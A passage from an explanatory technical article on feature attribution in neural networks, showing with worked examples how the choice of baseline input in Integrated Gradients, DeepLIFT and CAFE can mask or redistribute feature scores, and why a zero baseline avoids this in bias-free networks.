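# Reference leakage in attribution: how a baseline input can distort feature scores

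## What attribution scores are and why they need a baseline

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, the attribution score, which measures how much that feature raised or lowered the output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) scores the pixels of a retinal photograph for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, which gives a specialist some reason to trust the grade.

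Many attribution methods compare the input with a second input, called the baseline or reference input, which stands for the absence of anything informative. They then divide the difference between the network's two outputs among the features. Because the method has to run the network on the baseline, the baseline's own values enter the computation. If those values already produce some of a feature's effect, that part is missing from the feature's score. "Reference leakage" is a label for this entry of the baseline's values into the computation, not an established term. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the concern in a short passage of an appendix and argues that only a baseline of zeros is sure to avoid it.

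### What a network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the products. It then adds one more learned number, the bias term, which is the same whatever the input is and has nothing to do with social or statistical bias. For neuron j the result is

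zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

The neuron passes zⱼ through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Without these functions, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and attribution would be easy.

Dejl and colleagues count ReLU and GELU among the most common activation functions in recent networks. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it is slightly below zero for negative inputs, about −0.16 at z = −1. Tanh and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), are older but still in use. Tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid into the range from 0 to 1. At z = 0, ReLU, GELU and tanh return 0, while the sigmoid returns 0.5.

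The bias term sets a neuron's position on its activation curve when the input is zero. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias term of −10 outputs zero until its input exceeds 10.

### Scores for a weighted sum

The idea of a score is clearest in a linear model. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) uses a toy model of a saver's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts placed in two investments. If the saver puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by their weights would reverse this order, since 10 is larger than 1.05. The weights show where the next dollar would add the most, but they don't show how much each investment contributed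 to the existing capital.

These two scores contain a silent comparison with someone who invested nothing. Suppose the comparison is with a saver who put $90,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. The first investment now scores 1.05 × 10,000 = $10,500 and the second still scores $10,000, so a tenfold gap has almost closed although neither the model nor the saver has changed. In general, the score of feature i in a linear model is

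wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where x′ᵢ is the feature's value in the baseline. A bias term, if the model has one, appears in both outputs and cancels. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the same formula for linear models with independent features, with the feature's average in the place of x′ᵢ.

Changing the baseline of a linear model shifts each feature's score by a fixed amount, which anyone who knows the weights can calculate and undo. No such simple correction exists for a neural network, because each feature's effect depends on the others. Together, the features determine where each neuron sits on its activation curve.

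### Why the network cannot do without a stand-in

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. Making this comparison directly would mean deleting a feature and running the network again, but the network has weights for every input position and needs a number in each. Ancona and colleagues point out that current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining.

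Retraining is possible in principle. Lundberg and Lee describe an older technique, Shapley regression values, that trains a separate model on every subset of the features. With 20 features, this requires more than a million models, and only the one trained on all the features is the model that needs explaining.

So practitioners simulate a missing feature by feeding in a value they assume is uninformative. The weakness, which Ancona and colleagues also note, is that this value must itself be a valid input. If black stands for "missing", the network receives the same input for a missing pixel as for one that really is black.

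### Integrated Gradients

The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly, needs no baseline, but it can be zero for a feature that contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so using it as the score would give x a score of zero, even though only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

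Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over a whole journey from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 to 1. As α increases, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with every feature covering the same fraction of its distance at each step. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, as it should be.

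Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Other paths from the baseline to the input would give other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. Two features are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

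### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which reaches a similar result one neuron at a time. It begins with a reference run, a forward pass on the baseline that gives every neuron a reference activation. A second forward pass, on the actual input, shows how far each neuron has moved from that reference. A backward pass then computes a multiplier for each step of the computation, which is the change in the step's output per unit of change in its input.

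For a weighted sum the multiplier is simply the weight. For an activation function f, the Rescale rule divides the difference in output by the difference in input:

m = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z is the neuron's weighted sum on the input and z̄ its weighted sum on the baseline. Geometrically, m is the slope of the straight line that joins two points on the activation curve, whereas the gradient is the slope of the curve at one point. (When z and z̄ nearly coincide, the gradient can take over, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.) To score a feature, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route from that feature to the output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the total by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

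In the one-ReLU network, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 on the baseline and −1 on the input, so the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The route also passes through two weights of −1, whose product is 1, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the same as before.

DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds. In experiments on image and text networks, Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely except where a network multiplies features together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, because its results depend on the internal wiring. For reference leakage, it matters more that both methods use the baseline throughout the calculation, whereas a linear model requires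 subtracting it only once. In Integrated Gradients, the baseline determines every point at which the method takes a gradient, and in DeepLIFT it enters the slope at every neuron.

### Completeness and the missingness property

Both methods have a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, or Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′). For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change. Shrikumar and colleagues call the property summation-to-delta and design their rules around it. In the savings example with the $90,000 baseline, the scores of $10,500 and $10,000 add up to $20,500, which is $115,000 minus the $94,500 that the other saver would have.

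Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Two methods that both satisfy completeness divide the output of 1 differently. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the first number, while a method based on Shapley values, which switches the features on one after the other and averages over both orders, assigns ½ to each.

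The missingness property comes from Lundberg and Lee, who require that a feature missing from the input receive a score of zero. They record which features are present with a list of ones and zeros, separate from the feature values. When a baseline value stands in for absence, however, "missing" can only mean "equal to the baseline". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey and taxonomy of these methods, states the rule in these terms, with a score of zero if xᵢ = x′ᵢ. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy it automatically because both multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use "missingness" more loosely for the general idea of a feature's absence, and connect the choice of baseline to it.

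### How zero became the usual baseline

Much of today's practice goes back to three papers from the spring of 2017, which introduced Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Lundberg and Lee's framework. In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues called for a default or "neutral" input, chosen using knowledge of the field and guided by the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they used all zeros because that was the background value. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Lundberg and Lee described DeepLIFT's reference as a typical, uninformative background value.

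Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the network's output on the baseline to be near zero, since by completeness the scores then add up to the output itself and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. They also asked that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal, because a near-zero output was not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" fell to zero, but attributions that used it as the baseline would carry traces of the altered photograph. For object recognition, a black image met both requirements. An image of pure noise would also convey that no object was there, but a black one could give cleaner pictures of the attributions.

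Sundararajan and colleagues also describe the baseline as a point where the prediction is neutral, but a neutral output isn't always near zero. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, equal probabilities mean 0.001 for each class, which is both neutral and near zero. With two classes, equal probabilities mean 0.5 for each, and an output near zero means the model confidently predicts the other class.

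Researchers still used zero baselines beyond images. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network) to zero. No word has an all-zero embedding, but they observed that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and they treated zero as the limit of that pattern. For molecules, they zeroed the descriptions of atoms and pairs of atoms. Ancona and colleagues soon called zero the "canonical choice". They justified it in part by noting that an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero if a network has no bias terms and its activation functions return 0 at 0. Real networks do have bias terms, but their output on zeros was often close to zero, so Ancona and colleagues considered the choice reasonable, although arbitrary.

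Recent writers are more cautious about the baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat it as one of five choices that define an attribution method, and list the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred images as alternatives to the zero vector. They write that zero is still the default in many implementations but is "often pathological", for instance because black pixels are themselves features of an image. They accept that scores change with the baseline, provided that researchers report which one they used. They illustrate this with the function F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are complete and correct relative to their baselines. The output depends on the first feature just as much in both cases, but the second baseline gives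 that feature a score of 0 only because it already supplies the feature's value.

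## How a baseline's own values can hide a feature's effect

In the product function of Sarpong and Commey, the first feature received no score because the baseline (1, 0) already contained that feature's value. Dejl and colleagues describe a similar danger for neural networks in general. Their paper, published in June 2025 in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is mainly about conflicts, in which one feature pushes a neuron up while another pushes it down. It also introduces an attribution method, CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), that scores each feature's positive and negative effects separately. CAFE needs a baseline, and Dejl and colleagues give advice on choosing one in appendix B.3.

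The advice goes back to the first version of the work, *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023). For continuous tabular data, Dejl and colleagues name zeros, means and medians as common choices. They consider zeros "slightly more principled", partly because of the output that a zero input produces and partly because of leakage. With any other baseline, they argue, the network may use the baseline's values in its computations, "potentially masking their effect on the prediction" when the method calculates the scores. They make this argument in a single sentence, without an example or derivation. They concede that a vector of zeros often lies outside the range of realistic data, and that means or medians may be more appropriate in that respect.

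### What drops out of the scores

The sentence is short enough to need some unpacking. Take a neuron j in the first layer. On the baseline, its weighted sum is

z̄ⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢx′ᵢ + bⱼ

Feature i's part of zⱼ, the weighted sum on the input, splits into two terms:

wⱼᵢxᵢ = wⱼᵢx′ᵢ + wⱼᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

DeepLIFT and similar methods start from the differences between the two runs, so they pass on only the last term. The term wⱼᵢx′ᵢ does not enter feature i's score, but it is still part of z̄ⱼ, so it helps determine where on the activation curve the comparison begins for feature i and every other feature that feeds the neuron.

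Reference leakage occurs when these wⱼᵢx′ᵢ terms enter the reference run. It can cause masking, where a feature's score shrinks or vanishes because the baseline already supplies some or all of the feature's effect. It can also cause redistribution, where the new starting point on the curve changes the scores of other features. A baseline value leaks whenever both it and its weight are non-zero. The harm depends on the size of the terms and the shape of the activation function. The calculation is the same in deeper layers, with the previous layer's reference activations in place of x′ᵢ.

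CAFE differs from DeepLIFT in one detail, which is that it does the reference run on a copy of the network with every bias term set to zero. For a neuron without a bias term, the two reference runs are identical.

### One neuron, six baselines

A single neuron with two inputs and no bias term is enough to show both masking and redistribution:

f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

For the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is 4 − 1 = 3, and the output is also 3. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 raises the output from 3 to 4, so the second feature lowers the output by 1.

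With the baseline (0, 0), the weighted sum moves from 0 to 3 and so does the output. The slope in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is therefore 1, and the scores (weight times distance times slope) are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for x₁ and −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 for x₂. Other baselines give other scores for the same neuron and the same input:

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Slope | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
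|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ¾ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers. The weighted sum moves at a constant rate from z̄ to z along the method's straight path, so the average gradient along that path equals the Rescale slope.

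One reason the scores change is that x₂ has the same value in the baselines (1, 1) and (0, 1) as in the input, so the missingness property forces its score to zero. Any attribution method that satisfies missingness and completeness gives the same result, because x₂ must receive 0 and the scores must add up to 3, which leaves 3 for x₁. The choice of baseline alone has removed the negative effect of x₂ from the explanation.

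A baseline can also mask only part of a feature's effect. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets a score of 2 instead of 4, because the baseline already contains half of the feature's value. A reader couldn't tell from the score alone that half of the effect is missing.

The score of x₁ can change even when its own baseline value stays the same. With either baseline, (0, 0) or (0, 1), x₁ rises from 0 to 2, but its score is 4 with the first and 3 with the second. With the baseline (0, 1), the weighted sum starts at −1, where the ReLU outputs 0. The first half unit of x₁ only raises the sum to 0, so it has no effect on the output. The remaining 1.5 units, at a weight of 2, produce the score of 3. The Rescale rule spreads this loss evenly over the whole change in the sum, which gives a slope of ¾. The baseline's value of x₂ therefore lowers the score of x₁, which could not happen in a linear model.

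The sum of the scores may also change, which makes some of the leakage visible. With the baseline (1, 1), the scores add up to 2 while the output is 3, and the missing 1 is the neuron's output on the baseline. This gap understates the leakage because the baseline has removed 2 from the first feature's score and −1 from the second's, and these amounts partly cancel. In a network with many features, large amounts of opposite sign could leave the sum almost unchanged.

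### A neutral output is not enough

The baseline (0, 1) gives no such sign. Its output is 0, the same as the zero baseline's, and its scores also add up to 3. Their outputs alone therefore give no reason to prefer one baseline to the other, even though (0, 1) hides the negative effect of x₂ that (0, 0) reveals.

For this neuron, every baseline in which x₂ is at least twice x₁ gives an output of 0. With the baseline (1, 2), the second feature's score becomes positive. With (2, 4), the second feature's score is 3, the whole output, and the first feature's score is 0, even though x₂ has a negative weight and x₁ has a positive one. The arithmetic is correct, because lowering x₂ from 4 to 1 raises the weighted sum by 3, and one can defend these scores as answers to a different question. But a reader who takes the baseline to mean the absence of both features would conclude that x₂ produced the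 output.

The altered microscope photograph of Sundararajan and colleagues has the same flaw, but someone would have to design it to fool the network. The neuron above shows that ordinary values can have the same effect if two of them happen to cancel or one holds a ReLU closed.

This point has some practical relevance because researchers do construct baselines to produce a chosen output. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) describes a procedure that adjusts an existing baseline for an image classifier until all classes are about equally probable. Before the adjustment, the network gave "matchstick" a probability of 7.6% and "nematode" 5.7%. The procedure treats the pixel values as the weights of an extra layer in front of the network and trains that layer towards a uniform output. The resulting image still looked black, with pixel values between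 −5.0 and 5.25 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the network's output for it was much closer to uniform.

Values that small may not do much harm, though that also depends on the network's weights. But the training target constrains only the output. In the two-feature neuron, both (2, 4) and (0, 0) would meet an equivalent target. This baseline's values are probably small because the search began at a black image and didn't have to change it much.

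A zero baseline can also produce a score of zero for a different reason. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) considers features that record whether something is present, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Against a baseline of zeros, the missingness property again gives every absent item a score of zero, even if its absence is informative. This loss comes from how the data represent absence rather than from leakage in the sense used here, because a value of zero contributes nothing to the weighted sum in either the reference run or the real one.

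### When features multiply

In the ReLU neuron, x₂ lost its score because it equalled its baseline value. Where features multiply each other, a feature can lose its score even when it differs from its baseline value. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different orders of switching the features on. They argue that a good baseline value should remove everything in the network that depended on the feature, without adding anything new. If a network recognises a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together, blurring the forehead may leave part of that combined effect in place. Black patches may remove the head but form a dark line that the network also responds to.

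Their worked example is the function

f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3)

with the input x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, so that the output is w. Setting x_p to 2 or x_q to 3 makes the product zero, which is why Ren and colleagues treat (2, 3) as the correct baseline. It gives each feature a Shapley value of ½w.

With the baseline (1, 1), the function starts at 2w instead of 0. Raising x_q from 1 to 4 lowers the output by 3w if x_p is still at its baseline value, but increases it by 3w if x_p has already reached 3. These effects average to zero, so x_q appears irrelevant even though its input value is three units from its baseline value. x_p gets −w, which has the wrong sign. The baseline changes these scores because it sets one of the values at which each feature is held while the other's effect is measured, and here x_q's two effects happen to cancel.

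A baseline of zeros would be even worse for this function. The same calculation with the baseline (0, 0) gives −3w and −2w. The constants 2 and 3 act as bias terms, and the argument that zero is the only safe baseline applies to networks without them.

Ren and colleagues also looked for such effects in trained image classifiers. They split the network's output into contributions from combinations of features. They then replaced features with baseline values and calculated the ratio of the contributions that remained or newly appeared to those in the original image. A lower ratio is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ratio was 1.17 for zero baselines and 0.30 for mean baselines. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, zero baselines did better, with 0.66 against 0.80 for the mean. Baseline values that they optimised for this purpose reached 0.22 on MNIST and 0.12 on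 CIFAR-10.

This is evidence that common baselines leave or create substantial effects in real networks, and that the size of the problem varies with the data. The ratio combines effects that survive from the original image with effects that the replacement creates, so it doesn't measure reference leakage alone. It also favours the optimised values almost by construction, because Ren and colleagues designed them to reduce the effects that the ratio measures.

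### A change of baseline that reverses the signs

Dejl and colleagues give an example in which the baseline reverses the signs of both scores, although they use it to make a different point. The example is a single GELU neuron with no bias, and their worked calculation gives its weights as 50 for x₁ and −51 for x₂. The input is (2, 2) and the baseline is (1, 1), so the weighted sum is 100 − 102 = −2 on the input and 50 − 51 = −1 on the baseline. The GELU outputs are about −0.0455 and −0.1587, respectively. From baseline to input, the output therefore rises by 0.1132 while the weighted sum falls by 1.

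The Rescale slope is −0.1132. Each feature has moved by 1, which gives

x₁: 50 × 1 × (−0.1132) = −5.66

x₂: −51 × 1 × (−0.1132) = +5.77

Each feature's score has the opposite sign from its weight. With the same method and a baseline of zeros, the weighted sum falls from 0 to −2 and the output from 0 to −0.0455, so the slope is +0.0228. The scores become +2.28 for x₁ and −2.32 for x₂.

Dejl and colleagues report the same two numbers for another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the output and, in its basic form, divides each neuron's output in proportion to the weighted inputs. It has no explicit baseline, but Ancona and colleagues point out that one can interpret it as implicitly using a baseline of zeros.

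The reversal comes from the shape of GELU. As z decreases from zero, the curve falls to a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, then rises back towards zero. The baseline (1, 1) puts the neuron at z = −1, already past the minimum. The curve only rises from there to −2, so anything that pushes the sum further down appears to raise the output. A comparison that starts from z = 0 includes the whole dip. A ReLU could not produce this particular reversal, because its output never falls as its input rises.

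The baseline is not the only cause, however, as the scores of other methods for the same neuron show:

| Method | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1, 1) | −5.66 | 5.77 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (1, 1) | 24.56 | −24.44 |
| LRP | zeros, implied | 2.28 | −2.32 |
| Gradient × Input | zeros, implied | −8.52 | 8.69 |

DeepLIFT's alternative rule, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately and approximates Shapley values. It uses the same baseline as the Rescale rule but doesn't reverse the signs. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient at the input. Ancona and colleagues also count it as a method with an implied zero baseline, but it does reverse the signs, because the activation curve slopes the wrong way at z = −2. So a zero baseline is neither necessary nor sufficient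 for scores whose signs match the weights. The signs depend on the stretch of the activation curve that a method uses, and for the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients the baseline sets one end of that stretch.

It's also hard to say which signs are correct, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases the neuron's output by about 49 if x₂ hasn't changed, but lowers it by 0.05 if x₂ has already risen to 2. The example shows that changing the baseline can reverse an explanation even when the input and method stay the same, but not that the zero baseline gives the correct explanation.

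Dejl and colleagues see the size of the scores as the problem in this example, and call it "attribution score explosion". GELU approaches zero for very negative inputs, so x₂ could raise the output from its baseline value of −0.16 by at most 0.16, far less than the 5.77 that the Rescale rule assigns to it. CAFE therefore caps its scores. In its least conflict-sensitive setting, with the same baseline of (1, 1), it gives x₁ a score of −0.05 and x₂ a score of +0.16. These sizes are reasonable, but the signs are still reversed because the cap does not change the baseline's influence.

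### Effects that other causes hide

A missing or misleading score doesn't by itself show that the baseline is at fault. Conflicts between features, the paper's main subject, can hide an effect even with a baseline of zeros. Dejl and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network that outputs 1 if its two binary inputs agree and 0 if they differ. On the input (1, 1), the two features cancel each other inside both hidden neurons. Changing either feature to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0, yet DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give each a score of zero. The baseline supplies none of the features' effects here, but the output for (0, 0) is also 1, so the methods have no difference to divide between the features, and their scores don't reflect the cancellation.

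The name "reference leakage" is also easy to confuse with label leakage, which Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe in *Don't be fooled* (2023). Many attribution methods score features for one class at a time, which the user selects. Features that count against that class tend to get low scores. A reader who looks only at the highest-scoring features therefore sees mostly evidence for the class, which makes it appear more likely than it is.

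Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge summary containing "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" means "patient"). The full text might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. They prove that when a method computes its scores for the true class, the selected features can predict that class better than all the features together, which means the selection itself reveals the class. If the method uses the predicted class instead, this can't happen on average, but the explanation of an individual case can still make the prediction look too certain.

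Label leakage puts information about the chosen class into the explanation, while reference leakage puts the baseline's values into the computation from which the explanation starts. Label leakage can occur without a baseline. Jethani and colleagues include SmoothGrad among the methods that depend on the class, and it uses no baseline because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Reference leakage can also occur in a model without classes, such as the neuron f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), which has only one numerical output. Integrated Gradients depends on both a class and a baseline when it explains a classifier, so it can have both problems.

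## Why a zero input is safe in a network without bias terms

In appendix B.3, Dejl and colleagues call a baseline of zeros "the only option" that guarantees that the network uses none of the baseline's values. Written out in steps, the argument seems to be this:

1. The reference run takes place on a copy of the network without bias terms.
2. When the input to this copy is all zeros, every neuron in it outputs zero, and so does the last layer.
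3. The baseline's values therefore contribute nothing to the reference run and cannot mask a feature's effect.
4. With any other baseline, some of its values would enter the computation.

The conclusion that the neurons stay at zero is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses the baseline's values.

### The bias-free reference model

The bias-free reference model is a copy of the explained network with the same layers, weights and activation functions but no bias terms. CAFE runs only the baseline through this copy and runs the actual input through the original network. The two runs therefore differ in their bias terms as well as their inputs, and CAFE accounts for the difference in bias terms by reporting a separate score for them. The copy's accuracy doesn't matter because nobody uses it to make predictions.

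Removing the bias terms from f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the one-ReLU network from the account of Integrated Gradients, gives −ReLU(−x). When the input is zero, the hidden neuron in the original network has a weighted sum of 1 and outputs 1, purely because of its bias term. Without that term, both values are 0.

Even with its bias terms set to zero, a network can turn a zero input into a nonzero signal, because other parts of the network can add constants. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call these constants implicit biases. One source is batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a running average from each neuron's weighted sum and divides the result by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. If the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 2, a sum of 0 becomes (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the next layer no longer receives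 a zero. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks.

Transformers for tabular data can contain another such constant, a learned vector that the network places in front of every input's features. Dejl and colleagues treat this vector as a bias. They define the bias-free copy only as having all biases set to zero, so anyone who builds one for a new type of network has to find the constants that act as biases but aren't called biases.

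### How zeros pass through the layers

Suppose that the copy contains no such constants and that its activation function satisfies f(0) = 0. For a neuron j in the first layer, an input of zeros gives

z̄ⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ × 0 + 0 = 0

whatever the weights are. The neuron then outputs f(0) = 0. Since this is true of every neuron in the first layer, the second layer also receives nothing but zeros, and the same calculation applies there and in every later layer.

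Other common components also output zeros when their inputs are zeros. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of zeros, a pooling layer takes the maximum or average of zeros, and a skip connection adds the zeros of an earlier layer to those of a later one.

In regression, the last layer is usually a plain weighted sum, so a zero input gives a prediction of 0. In classification with C classes, the output for each class is also 0. The softmax function, which turns these outputs into probabilities, then gives each class a probability of e⁰/(C × e⁰) = 1/C. Dejl and colleagues leave out the softmax when they compute scores, so their reference output is zero in both cases.

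Equal probabilities are an obvious neutral point for a classifier, but a prediction of zero in regression is less obviously neutral because its meaning depends on the target's units. Zero would be an extreme prediction for a network that predicts body temperature in degrees Celsius.

Ancona and colleagues had already used the same observation to prove, as part of their Proposition 3, that LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give identical scores if the network has no bias terms and f(0) = 0. Under those conditions, every hidden neuron is zero in the reference run, so DeepLIFT's slope reduces to f(z)/z, the multiplier that LRP uses. This is why the two methods gave the same scores for the GELU neuron with a baseline of zeros. Ancona and colleagues state the condition f(0) = 0, which appendix B.3 doesn't mention. Their result covers only networks without bias terms, but using a bias-free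 copy for the reference run extends the observation to networks that have them.

### A stronger result for ReLU networks

If the explained network itself has no bias terms and uses only ReLUs, a zero baseline has a further advantage. Srinivas and Fleuret note that multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, work with the condition

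F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

and setting α to 0 gives F(0) = 0 at once.

Without bias terms, every weighted sum in the network also grows in proportion to α as the input is scaled up from zero (α = 0) to its full value (α = 1), and none changes sign. Each ReLU therefore stays either active or inactive after the start of the path, and the gradient stays constant. This makes averaging the gradients unnecessary, so the Integrated Gradients score for a feature is its value times the gradient at the input. For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the input (2, 1), the gradient is (2, −1) and the scores are 4 and −1, as before.

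Hesse and colleagues were interested in this result because computing only one gradient saves enough time to make it practical to produce scores at every step of training. For reference leakage, the result means that a zero baseline does not affect where any ReLU switches on or off along the path. It also matters less whether zero is an off-data input, since the gradient near zero is the same as the gradient at the real input.

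These benefits apply only to networks that have no bias terms and whose activation function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, as ReLU does. Hesse and colleagues remove the bias terms from the network they explain, and report a surprisingly minor effect on accuracy in two areas of application. CAFE explains a network that still has its bias terms, so the benefits don't apply to it. GELU satisfies f(0) = 0 but is curved, which is why Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline disagreed about the GELU neuron.

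### Non-zero baselines that leave every neuron at zero

A baseline of zeros is not the only one that can leave the neurons at zero. Take the neuron

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with the baseline (1, 1). Its weighted sum on the baseline is 1 − 1 = 0, and its output is 0. Someone who looked only at the neuron in the reference run could not tell this baseline from (0, 0).

The scores differ, however. For the input (3, 1), the weighted sum and the output are both 2. Both baselines have a weighted sum of 0, so the Rescale slope is 1 in both cases. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. With (1, 1), they are 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 for x₁ and −1 × (1 − 1) = 0 for x₂. The weighted values of the baseline (1, 1) are 1 and −1, which cancel in the neuron's sum. Each is still subtracted from its own feature's score, so the negative effect of x₂ disappears.

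With the earlier baseline (0, 1), the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) had an output of 0 but a weighted sum of −1. Here the weighted sum is also 0, which is the same starting point on the activation curve as with a baseline of zeros. The slope is therefore unchanged, and the only fault is masking.

There are many baselines like this. In a network with 50 features and 20 neurons in its first layer, requiring all 20 weighted sums to be zero gives 20 linear equations in 50 unknowns, so a baseline can move away from zero in at least 30 independent directions. If the network has no bias terms and f(0) = 0, all of these baselines leave every neuron in every layer at zero and produce an output of zero. DeepLIFT's multipliers are then the same as with a baseline of zeros. Each feature's score differs by its multiplier times its baseline value, but these differences add up to zero across the features, so checking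 the total doesn't reveal the problem either.

The word "only" in appendix B.3 is therefore wrong if it refers to keeping the neurons at zero. It is right if "using" a baseline value means that the value makes a non-zero contribution to some weighted sum, even one that another contribution cancels. To rule this out, every single product must be zero:

wⱼᵢx′ᵢ = 0 for every feature i and every first-layer neuron j

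The product of a weight and a baseline value is zero only if one of them is zero. If feature i has a non-zero weight to at least one neuron, its baseline value x′ᵢ must therefore be 0 to meet the condition. If all its weights are zero, the feature has no effect on the output, and its score is zero with any baseline. The zero here is the value that enters the network, which may not be zero in the original data because the coding may have shifted it.

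Failing the condition doesn't always distort the scores. For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the input (0, 1), the weighted sum is −1 and the output is 0. The baseline (0, ½) has a weighted sum of −½, but the ReLU outputs 0 throughout, so both feature scores are 0, as they are with a baseline of zeros. Masking is still possible with other inputs when the baseline is non-zero, so a zero baseline is safer because it guarantees that there is no leakage.

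### Neurons that leave zero without using the baseline

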